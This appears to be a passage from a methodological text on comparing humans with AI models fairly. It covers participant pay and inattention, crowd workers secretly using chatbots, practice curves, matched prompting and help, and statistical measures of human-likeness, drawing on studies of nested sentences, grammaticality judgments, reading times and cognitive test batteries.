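A sensible default is a decent hourly wage plus a bonus large enough to notice. To check whether low pay is limiting scores, researchers can offer a random half of the participants twice the bonus. If the two halves score about the same, low pay is unlikely to explain why people scored below the model. If the better-paid half does clearly better, researchers should report that the baseline depends on the size of the bonus.

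### Checking for inattention

Some participants click at random no matter how much they are paid. Researchers usually check for this by mixing in a few items that any attentive person gets right, such as "once upon a" followed by "time" in a next-word task.

The pass mark for attention checks should allow for slips. If attentive people get each check right 97% of the time, requiring five out of five excludes 14% of them. Requiring four out of five excludes less than 1%, and someone choosing at random among four options would pass only about 1.6% of the time. Other useful signs of inattention are answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the question, long runs of the same button, and different answers to a repeated item.

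Researchers should fix their rules for excluding participants before they see any results, keep the check items out of the score, and never exclude anyone for a low score on the main task. It also helps to publish the average with and without the excluded participants. If the two averages differ by ten points, readers need to know that the result depends on a judgment about effort.

### Participants who secretly use AI

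If participants ask a chatbot for the answers, the human baseline partly measures a model. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model when asked to summarize research abstracts. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of participants on Prolific said they had used one to help answer open-ended survey questions. These rates may not apply to every baseline, because people have less reason to use a chatbot when they only have to press a button. They have more reason to use one when a task involves long documents, because pasting in the text saves hours of reading.

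Attention checks no longer catch participants who use AI. In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent he built to fill in surveys passed 99.8% of attention checks. It could also play a consistent character with a suitable age and education. Models have improved since then, and a participant playing ARC-AGI-3 at home could now get help from systems that solve all of its games.

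How much copying from a model distorts the baseline depends on how the study summarizes its human data. Suppose honest participants get 30% of tokens right, the model gets 56%, and one participant in five copies the model. The human average rises to about 35%, so most of the gap remains. But the "best human" is almost certainly a copier, so the study compares the model with itself. Percentiles are also distorted, because about half of the copiers will score above the model by luck. The model therefore can't rank much above the 90th percentile, even if it beats every honest participant.

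Testing in person, as the ARC Prize Foundation did, is the most dependable safeguard, with phones put away and a locked browser. It costs more and restricts the sample to people who live nearby. For online studies, simple measures helped in a second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues. About 30% of workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. These measures are worthwhile because they cost very little, but roughly one participant in seven still used a model.

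Short time limits discourage participants from using AI on quick tasks such as guessing the next word, because consulting another program takes longer than answering. They don't work for long documents, which people need time to read. Researchers can also log pasted text and switches to other windows, but these logs don't show whether someone used a second device. Showing the text as an image stops participants from copying it, but they can still take a screenshot. Researchers should tell participants what the software records. Participants are more likely to admit using AI afterwards if the study promises to pay them anyway.

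Excluding anyone whose score looks too good would remove the most talented participants along with the cheats. A better test for cheating is to have a random subset of participants, perhaps 40, do the task under supervision. If they score well below the people at home, and both groups had the same pay and instructions, outside help is a likely reason. The supervised score is then the safer baseline, despite the smaller sample. Large bonuses encourage cheating as well as honest effort, so studies that need high stakes have the strongest case for supervising participants in person.

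## Training participants and prompting models

Honest, well-paid participants can still do badly at a task because it is new to them. Researchers therefore usually give people instructions, worked examples and some practice before the test. The nearest equivalent for a model is a few-shot prompt, which places worked examples before the test item. If only the people or only the model gets such help, that may explain the difference in their scores, as a dispute about grammar shows.

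### The nested-sentence dispute

In "The singers that the painter behind the drummers admires are late", one clause is nested inside another. The outer subject, "singers", takes the plural verb "are", and the inner subject, "painter", takes the singular verb "admires". The inner verb is harder to get right, because the plural nouns on both sides of "painter" make it easy to choose "admire" by mistake. People rarely write such sentences and almost never say them. Linguists care about them because many consider such nesting, called recursion, fundamental to human language.

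In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested 61 Italian psychology students on nested sentences in Italian. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, and the students had to report whether the sentence contained a mistake. Each student judged 540 sentences in two sessions of about 45 minutes. Both sessions began with 40 practice trials, which used different vocabulary from the test. After every answer, in both practice and test trials, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). Even so, the students were only slightly better than chance at noticing a wrong inner verb in the longer nested sentences (p = 0.028), while an LSTM network did worse than chance.

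In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues then tested several Transformers in English, including four sizes of GPT-2. Each model received the beginning of a sentence, with no instructions or examples, and scored a point if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The largest GPT-2 was almost perfect on short sentences such as "The singers that the painter admires are late". Adding three words, such as "behind the drummers", pushed every English model below chance when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The paper concludes that Transformers process syntax in a brittle way compared with humans. An earlier version (2021) was titled *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*.

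Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, objects that the students had far more help than the models. They had practice and feedback, and they knew that the experimenter wanted correct answers. A model without a prompt has to infer what kind of text it is continuing, and the internet is full of jokes and hurried forum comments with bad grammar. Lampinen compares testing a model this way to shouting a question at a stranger on the street.

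He therefore put two or eight correct sentences before each test item and gave the result to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. The two-sentence prompts contained only short nested sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." The eight-sentence prompts also included simple sentences and one or two long nested ones, but never the hardest pattern. None of the prompts shared vocabulary with the test.

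| Outer, inner and third noun | Students' errors, first encounter after practice | Chinchilla, no examples | Two examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular, singular | 15% | 25% | 4% | 4% |
| Singular, singular, plural | 33% | 72% | 8% | 8% |
| Plural, singular, singular | 62% | 41% | 6% | 6% |
| Plural, singular, plural | 54% | 92% | 19% | 16% |
| Average of the four patterns with a plural inner noun | 25% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

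With two examples, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the students in all eight patterns, even when Lampinen used the students' results from the whole experiment. A version with a tenth of the parameters did too.

The error rate of 92% is informative because a model that knew nothing about the grammar would be wrong about half the time. Without examples, Chinchilla made most of its errors when the correct verb was singular, so it seems to have had a strong preference for plural verbs. Lampinen suggests that such a preference can determine a model's answers on hard items even if the model has some grasp of the grammar. Two short examples removed most of this preference.

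The examples apparently didn't have to teach the model nesting. Eight sentences without nesting, such as "The magician says that the journalist is nice", brought its error rate on the hardest pattern well below the students'. They probably just signaled that careful, grammatical sentences would follow. Instructions of the kind people get, which told Chinchilla that it was about to take part in a language study and should use correct grammar, hardly changed its errors. Announcing a list of difficult but grammatical sentences from the linguist Noam Chomsky helped much more, though the model stayed below chance on the hardest pattern. The same instructions can therefore help people and models to very different degrees. Newer models might respond better to ordinary instructions, since developers train them to follow them.

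### What the students' first answers show

Lampinen also reanalyzed the answers of the 55 students who completed the Italian experiment. When they first saw a wrong inner verb in the hardest pattern after the practice block, they missed it 54% of the time. With only about 55 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 67%, so the students may have been guessing or may have had modest skill.

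They each encountered this kind of error only five times. Their error rate tended to fall from one encounter to the next, but the trend was inconclusive (p = 0.063). If the estimated slope is right, the rate would have dropped from 54% at the first encounter to about 32% at the fifth, a large gain from very little experience. A larger study could settle whether the trend is real.

Lampinen acknowledges that some differences between the human and model tests remain. The students read Italian and the models read English. Lakretz and colleagues found that their English models erred more with singular subjects, whereas earlier Italian networks had erred more with plural ones, so the same pattern may not be equally hard in both languages. The students also had to notice a mistake and report it by the end of the sentence, while Chinchilla chose between two verb forms. An unsure student who tends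 to answer "correct" will miss most mistakes, so a 50% miss rate isn't quite equivalent to a 50% error rate in a choice between two forms. Chinchilla is also an old model by now.

Despite these differences, the results undermine the claim that Transformers can't handle such sentences. They support the task claim that Chinchilla, given a short prompt, did better than briefly trained students. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) interprets the evidence similarly and adds that people, too, may need some experience before they do well on the hardest cases. Nobody has given the students ten hours of practice, so their limit is unknown. Chinchilla was also trained on far more text than any student had read, and we don't yet know whether a similar model could learn these structures from the amount of text a person reads.

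In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested people and models on comprehension questions about sentences with up to six levels of nesting. To keep people from getting used to the format, they showed each of 24 volunteers a single sentence and asked six questions about it. They gave the models detailed rules for phrasing their answers, such as writing "none" when an action had no consequence.

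On sentences with a plausible meaning, human accuracy fell from 83% at one level of nesting to 39% at three, then rose to 72% at four. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may change their strategy when meaning and grammar conflict. But each figure comes from 18 answers, given by three people about one sentence, so a single awkward sentence could explain the dip. At four levels, people scored between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averages of 58% without extended reasoning and 86% with it. Preventing practice is reasonable if the claim is about how people handle such sentences at first sight, but it leaves open whether the volunteers would have done much better on their tenth sentence.

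### Baselines from people with too little practice

In 2007, the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu had beaten university students at a memory test. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, for as little as a fifth of a second, before white squares covered them. The player then touched the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. At the shortest exposure, Ayumu succeeded about 80% of the time and the students about 40%. Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that young chimpanzees might have something like a photographic memory.

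However, Ayumu had been working with numerals on a touchscreen for years, and the students had hardly practised. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns let two people practise the task, and their accuracy reached Ayumu's. Two people are enough to refute the idea that humans can't do this, but not to show that people learn the task as easily as chimpanzees do, or in the same way.

Video games have had a similar problem. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the picture on the screen. The human baseline came from one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes. DQN had about 38 days of playing time per game. The researchers expressed its results as:

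normalized score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human − random play)

In *Breakout*, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, which gives DQN a normalized score of 1,327%. In 2019, Marin Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using human world records as the baseline instead. With the *Breakout* record they used, 864 points, DQN's normalized score is only 46%. World records are too high a baseline for most purposes, because the record holders may have practised for years and didn't have to stop after five minutes. Still, "better than a tester with two hours' practice" would have described DQN's result more accurately than "human-level".

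The people who set the human baseline for ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories with five guesses per photograph, also practised different amounts. In a 2015 paper by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, one annotator practised on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 others and got 5.1% wrong. A second practised on 100 images, labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. The best program of 2014, GoogLeNet, had an error rate of just under 7%, so it did worse than the first annotator but much better than the second.

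The 5.1% error rate became the standard human figure. In February 2015, Microsoft researchers announced that they had surpassed human-level performance with an error rate of 4.94%. The annotator's score, based on 1,500 images, has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, seven times the size of Microsoft's lead. More practice may explain why the first annotator did better than the second, particularly since the categories include more than 100 breeds of dog. Talent or patience could also explain the difference, and one person at each level of practice is too few to rule them out.

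Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues published a more careful comparison in 2020, after a year of work. They trained five people, who first helped to correct the answer key so that a photograph could have several right labels. Only the newest models matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects, people were 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model, and 10 points more accurate on a newer set of photographs. Part of the change since 2015 may be due to the new answer key rather than training. Still, well-prepared people matched or beat the best models five years after the first "superhuman" result.

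### How to run a practice curve

A practice curve plots people's performance against how much they have practiced. To produce one, researchers alternate practice blocks with test blocks and check whether test scores are still rising.

The test blocks need items that participants have never seen, or people may remember the answers. Assigning items to blocks at random keeps easier items in the last block from being mistaken for learning. The practice blocks should give feedback that includes the right answer, because people learn little from being told only that they were wrong. The test blocks should give no feedback, so that the researchers know how much training participants had before each score. The Italian experiment didn't separate practice from testing, so its participants may have kept learning throughout the test.

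Test blocks also have to be large. Researchers need about 1,000 guesses before the practice and 1,000 after it to measure a change in top-1 accuracy in the token game with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. At roughly 100 guesses an hour, one person would spend ten hours on each test. Twenty people making 50 guesses each can provide the same precision in half an hour, so measuring the average curve of a group is usually better. The same people have to stay in the group throughout, because the curve will rise if the weakest drop out, even if nobody learns.

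Researchers should choose a stopping rule for practice before training starts. The simplest is a fixed number of hours. Another is to stop when doubling the amount of practice has raised the group's average score by less than one point, provided the test blocks are large enough to detect a gain that small. Stopping each person after an unusually good block would let luck inflate their score, so the final score should come from new items given after practice ends.

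On many tasks, people improve quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple description is that each doubling of practice adds the same number of points:

score after t hours = score after 1 hour + b × log₂ t

Suppose people guess 29% of tokens correctly after one hour of practice, and a small model gets 48%. People need another 19 points to match it. If b is 4 points per doubling of practice time, they need 19 / 4 = 4.75 doublings. Because 2 to the power of 4.75 is about 27, they could match the model after about 27 hours, which is less than a working week. If b is 1 point, they need 19 doublings, or 524,288 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 262 years.

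Both groups have the same score after one hour, so a one-hour study can't distinguish them. After five hours, the first group would have gained about 9 points and the second about 2, a difference that a study with a group of 20 could detect. The seven practised token guessers, whose scores stayed near the average, look more like the second group, although nobody has published their hourly scores.

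The formula can also fail when someone discovers a better method. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who increased the number of digits he could repeat from 7 to 79 over about 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner who had learned to remember groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. A forecast from his first few hours would have been far too low, and his final score would have been a poor guide to his memory for other material. Researchers making an ability claim therefore benefit from letting several people practise for a long time and encouraging them to share their methods.

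### Preparing experts for TasteVal

Experts need different preparation because they already have the general skill but may not know the latest work on the particular problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) addressed this in a comparison of AI systems and people published in October. The test has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a model. The person or AI system decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for both sides, carries them out. Both sides have 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor.

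Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review. During this time, the experts saw only a rough summary of the problem, so they could refresh their knowledge but couldn't begin solving it. This preparation seems a fair counterpart to the research papers in a model's training data. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

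The main measure is how much computing time experts and models need to reach the same result. If a model needs 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This compares the best human attempt on each problem with the model's average over six runs, which favors the humans and makes the model's lead more convincing.

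The study had no group of unprepared experts, so it doesn't show how much the reading helped. Reading also doesn't give people practice in directing experiments through a coding agent. At a multiplier of 2.3, experts would need to use 57% less computing time to catch up. At the lower end of the interval, they would need to use only 13% less, a reduction that a few practice projects might conceivably achieve.

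More help could also improve the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. Cost is another possible standard for equal treatment. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, so one human attempt cost as much as about 32 model attempts.

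### Matching the help on both sides

People and models should have the same information about the task when the test begins, even if they receive it in different ways. Before testing, researchers can list everything a participant will have learned by the first test item and check that the model's prompt conveys it.

| Help | For people | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The goal, the answer format and the scoring, in plain words | The same information, in wording that works for the model |
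| Examples | A few solved items that are not in the test | A few-shot prompt with items of the same kind and difficulty |
| Practice with feedback | Practice items, each followed by the right answer | The same items and right answers in the prompt |
| Feedback during the test | The right answer after each test item | Earlier test items, its own answers and the right answers kept in its context |
| Time to think | Enough time to work the answer out | Permission to reason before answering |

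Feedback during the test is the easiest of these to overlook. Researchers usually give a model each item in a fresh context, so it can't learn from earlier items, but a person who gets feedback 500 times may learn a great deal. The simplest solution is to give neither of them feedback during the test.

Examples also need to be chosen carefully. When Lampinen shuffled the sentences from his prompts, one of the new prompts contained mostly singular outer nouns with plural inner ones. With that prompt, Chinchilla made noticeably more errors on the reverse pattern. An unbalanced set of practice items could mislead people in the same way. It therefore makes sense to balance the examples, use several sets and report how much the scores vary between them. Lampinen also recommends putting equal effort into choosing examples for people and models. If researchers improved the human training materials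 over several pilot studies, they should be willing to improve the prompt too, using items that won't appear in the test.

If the budget allows, the safest design tests people with and without practice, and the model with and without examples. The nested-sentence dispute has data for three of these four conditions. On the hardest pattern, Chinchilla's error rate was 92% without examples and 16% with eight, and students' error rate was 54% the first time they saw it after practice. Nobody tested students without practice, who would have been the natural comparison for a model without examples.

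## Testing whether a model is human-like

Giving people and a model equal help makes a comparison of their scores fairer, but even a perfectly fair comparison of scores can't show that the two work alike. Suppose a person and a model each answer 70% of a test's questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%, so their results will match on 58%. A match rate of 60% would therefore be almost no evidence that they work alike.

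A model can become less human-like as its score improves. Many people think the capital of Australia is Sydney, so a model that always answers Canberra does not reproduce their mistake.

### Measures of likeness

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects a match rate for chance:

kappa = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) / (1 − matches expected by chance)

In the example, a match rate of 79% gives (0.79 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used this measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. Two people tended to fail on the same pictures, but the overlap between a person's errors and a network's was only slightly above chance.

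Kappa in this form ignores which wrong answer each side gave. To include that, researchers can compare how often people and the model choose each option, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ h(x) × log₂ [h(x) / m(x)]

Here h(x) is the share of people who choose answer x and m(x) is the share of the model's answers that are x. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. If 90% of people choose the right answer and 10% choose the same wrong answer, a model that gives that wrong answer 1% of the time has a divergence of 0.2 bits. A model that never gives it has an infinite divergence, so researchers add a small constant to every share.

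The constant added to each share can affect the divergence more than the model's behavior does. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) ran each model at least ten times per question and added a trillionth to each share. With that constant, a model that never gave the wrong answer in ten runs would have a divergence of 3.5 bits, although ten runs can't distinguish "never" from "1% of the time". More runs or a larger constant would make the measure more stable.

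Their study compared models that process pictures and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, and the results differed by measure. The more capable models were more similar to the children in which of six tasks were hard for them. Within a task, models and children were only slightly similar in which questions were hard. For example, children did relatively well at addition and models at fractions. In some tasks, including math, the smallest models came closest to making the same mistakes as the less able children, who were often younger. A claim that a model is "human-like" therefore needs to specify both the measure and the group of people used for comparison.

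Another approach is to change the conditions and see whether people and the model react in the same way. In the Stroop task, people name the color of the ink a word is printed in, and they make more errors when the word is the name of a different color. A human-like model should also make more errors in that case, and the increase should be similar in size to the increase in people.

All these measures need a noise ceiling, because even a perfect model of human behavior can't agree completely with noisy data. Researchers can estimate it by splitting the participants at random and correlating the two halves' scores across questions. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the whole group's scores is about 2r / (1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability. With r = 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87, so a model that correlates at 0.65 with the human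 scores has reached about three-quarters of the possible correlation. In the study with children, even the commercial models agreed with the children about which tasks were hard clearly less than two halves of the children agreed with each other.

Easy items can hide differences between models and people because they all give the same answers. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for pairs of sentences where two language models disagreed about which sentence was likelier, then asked people to choose the likelier one. Of the nine models tested, GPT-2 matched people's judgments best, but these pairs also revealed many cases where it disagreed with them.

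### Predicting the words people guess

Language models and participants in a cloze task both predict the next word. Jacobs and McCarthy (2020), in *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction*, compared three models' predictions with people's answers in a public dataset. The predictions corresponded closely to the words people produced, but the models gave those words too little probability. The shortfall was largest for content words, such as nouns and verbs.

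Part of this shortfall may come from the cloze task itself. Suppose every reader thinks "coffee" is 40% likely to come next and "tea" 35%. If they all type the word they think is most likely, "coffee" gets 100% of the answers. A model that gives "coffee" 40% matches every reader's belief but appears to give it far too little probability. Real readers differ on which word is most likely, which makes the distortion smaller. Asking each reader for a second and third guess would show how much of the shortfall this distortion explains.

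Reading times avoid this problem because participants don't have to produce an answer. Researchers usually measure a word's difficulty by its surprisal, a model's log loss on that word. They first predict reading times from simple properties such as word length, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. The larger the improvement, the better the model's predictions match readers' expectations.

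*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested how well surprisal from 17 models fit human reading times. The models came from three families and ranged from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal stories word by word, and the other came from the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets, each larger model fit worse than the one before, despite its lower perplexity.

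The larger models predicted reading times that were too short for nouns and adjectives in general, as well as for proper names. Oh and Schuler suggest that these models had memorized sequences that most readers have never seen.

Later studies support this explanation but don't settle it. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) reports that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and then get worse. That is roughly 1.5 billion words, about 15 times what a child has heard or read by the age of 12, so the best fit doesn't come from matching human experience. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) reports that the problem was greatest for the rarest words, which larger models learn to predict late in training and far too accurately.

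The model that fits best may be clearly wrong about people in other ways. An n-gram model predicts a word by counting how often it followed the last few words in a collection of text. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), the neural models that behave most like this fit reading times best. But Oh and Linzen reject n-gram models as an account of human prediction because people use much more context than the last few words. Perhaps few words in an ordinary story depend on distant context, so ignoring it hardly lowers a model's average fit.

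Specially written sentences are a stricter test. In "The old man the boat", readers take "old man" as a noun until the sentence stops making sense and they have to start again. Language models predict only mild difficulty for this sentence. People often accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because "table" is closer to the verb than "keys" is, and Transformers make this mistake much less often. To test the effect of knowledge, Oh and Linzen propose measuring how quickly people read sentences about real facts, then asking which facts they already knew. Researchers could then compare a model trained on many facts with knowledgeable readers.

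### Repeated passages

Memory makes the difference between people and models easier to see. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 participants five passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, each two to four times in a row. The words appeared one at a time for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, participants saw the last ten words and had ten seconds to type the next one. They knew that the text would repeat and earned a bonus for good performance. The researchers also retrained a small GPT-2 to predict whole words, as the participants did.

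When one passage was first presented, the words that people found easy were also easy for GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, but GPT-2 was almost perfect after seeing the passage once.

The falling correlation somewhat exaggerates the change. When a model gets nearly every word right, its scores hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly with anything. The gap in accuracy is better evidence, and an analysis of the network supports it. From the sixth of its twelve layers onward, GPT-2 has many components that find the previous occurrence of the current word and look up the word that followed it.

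Vaidya and colleagues then changed GPT-2's sixth layer so that the influence of distant words faded along the same curve as human memory. They adjusted the strength of this change on one passage and tested it on the others, where the model's accuracy moved closer to people's. The change also made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting new text, so it became more human-like partly by predicting less well.

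A study that used only the first presentation would have found that GPT-2 closely matched people. A claim that a model is human-like should therefore rest on results from several conditions, including at least one that tests a known human limit.

### The grammaticality dispute

Linguists often ask people whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked the same of ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3. They asked about 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, ten times each. The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and they often changed their answer when a question was repeated. Eighty people recruited online were far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences and gave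 more stable answers.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than grammar, because the model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a partner for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked whether the model gave the grammatical version a higher probability. Davinci2 and davinci3 were right almost every time, except on sentences with nested clauses, where people had scored only 47%. The more the probabilities favored a sentence over its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7.

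Hu and colleagues also repeated the original test with the wording people had seen, which asked for a C if the sentence was correct and an N if it wasn't. The bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 remained near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

A model's higher score than people's is poor evidence that it is human-like. The answer key marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. Some participants also accepted "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers do. A model that always follows the key outscores people by disagreeing with them in such cases.

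In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024), Leivada, Dentella and Günther accuse Hu and colleagues of a double standard. People judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to rank two versions of a sentence. Leivada and colleagues argue that if probability reflects grammar, some probability threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best threshold classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. For 13 other models and a second set of sentences, the figures ranged from 55% to 61%.

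A sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on its grammar, so the failure to find a threshold is less damaging than it looks. Suppose a common message has a probability of one in a million, and a particular grammatical mistake occurs one time in a thousand. The sentence with the mistake then has a probability of one in a billion, which is still higher than that of a grammatical sentence whose message has a probability of one in ten billion. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

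*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into a mathematical model and tested it on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. On the English sets, GPT-2 and Llama 3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs. Across all the sentences mixed together, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. A model can therefore have learned a grammatical contrast even if no probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

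Leivada and colleagues are right that people can judge a single sentence, and ranking sentences in pairs doesn't show that a model can do the same. But each of their human participants saw only ten different sentences, all testing the same grammatical point and each repeated ten times, so they could still compare good examples with bad ones. Participants' accuracy rose with repetition. The models, by contrast, received sentences on all eight grammatical points in a mixed order.

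| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question about one sentence | Whether the model's stated judgments agree with people's | Whether wrong answers come from poor grammar or from the question |
| Probabilities of a matched pair | Whether the model has learned the grammatical contrast | Whether it can judge a sentence on its own |
| One probability threshold for all sentences | Whether probability alone can sort good sentences from bad | Whether the model has learned the grammar, since the message also matters |
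| The same choice between two sentences, for people and model | Whether both rank sentences alike | How either would judge a sentence on its own |

The two groups are largely defending different claims. The matched pairs support the claim that these models had learned much of English grammar, while the yes-or-no answers support the claim that the GPT-3 models didn't report grammatical judgments as people do. Neither result supports a general claim about whether language models are human-like.

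A fairer test would give people and models the same formats. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) came close by having ChatGPT rate sentences against a reference sentence, rate them on a seven-point scale and choose between two sentences. The sentences covered 148 grammatical phenomena for which an earlier study had collected ordinary people's judgments.

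### Thirteen psychology experiments in text

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of this kind, tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychology experiments. The human results came from earlier studies.

In the n-back task, participants see letters one at a time and respond whenever the current letter matches the one a fixed number of steps back. With two steps, the series G, V, G calls for a response at the second G. Some nonmatching letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance. People mistakenly respond to lures more often than to other nonmatching letters, and so did the models. But the models also responded to 33% of the other nonmatching letters, compared with 7% for people. Checking only whether lures cause extra errors would have made the models look human-like.

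| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary letters, two steps back | 7% | 33% |
| Extra errors when word and color conflict (Stroop) | 5 points | 37 points |
| Drop in accuracy when repeating digits backward | 5 points | 42 points |
| Separation of right from wrong answers by stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Forgetting can't explain the false alarms, because the earlier letters stayed in the models' context. The models may have misunderstood the task, or they may have needed to reason before answering. Only three models could reason first, and they were the only ones that distinguished matches from lures better than people did. Larger size didn't solve the problem, since seven of the nine largest models that answered directly also made more false alarms than people did.

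The last row of the table gives the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The models were less accurate than people on these general-knowledge questions (66% against 72%) but stated higher confidence (86% against 79%). For 47 of the 54 models, confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well than it did for people.

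Hou and colleagues then looked at the probabilities that the models gave to the two possible answers. In the 41 models with enough data, these probabilities scored 0.76 at separating right from wrong answers, slightly better than people's stated confidence. The models' own stated confidence mostly did not reflect the information in their probabilities. Comparing people's stated confidence with a model's internal probabilities would raise the same double-standard objection as in the grammar dispute, so it is best to report both measures for the model.

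Answer labels also skewed the results. In another experiment, participants could bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 models always bet the same amount. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, always made the low bet even though it was right 87% of the time. When the researchers labeled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, most models kept choosing the same letter, so their bets reflected a preference for a label more than a lack of confidence.

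These results don't cover the strongest current systems, because the study included no closed models. Among the models it tested, the largest had much smaller gaps in the Stroop task and in stated confidence. The human comparison is also less exact than it looks in the table, because no people were tested on the text versions. For instance, the models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75% of the time and people 33%, but the models still had the digits in their input when they answered.

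### Human data from a different version of the task

Borrowing published human results saves money and is reasonable if the new task is the same as the old one, but the two are seldom the same. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about the differences. Their benchmark has AI agents complete ten behavioral experiments in a web browser, as online participants would, but no people have completed these versions. Of its 31 human baselines for accuracy, 24 come from the original participants' data. The researchers calculated three from published statistics and set the other four themselves.

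One of the experiments tests memory for pictures. In the original study, people saw two photographs and chose the one they had seen before, with up to 92.5% accuracy. CogArena shows one picture at a time and asks whether it is old or new. By the standard formulas, people with the same memory would get about 85% right in the new format, provided they have no general tendency to say "old" or "new". The researchers converted the original result in this way, but they also replaced the photographs with computer-generated patterns, which they think are easier to tell apart, and no formula corrects for that change. People would probably exceed the borrowed baseline, so the agents look better against it than they should.

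Such a shift can reverse a conclusion. CogArena converts an agent's result into a position on the human bell curve, using the original participants' average and spread. Suppose people averaged 80% in the original study, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but would average 90% on the new version. An agent that scores 85% on the new version would appear to beat 69% of people but would beat only 31%.

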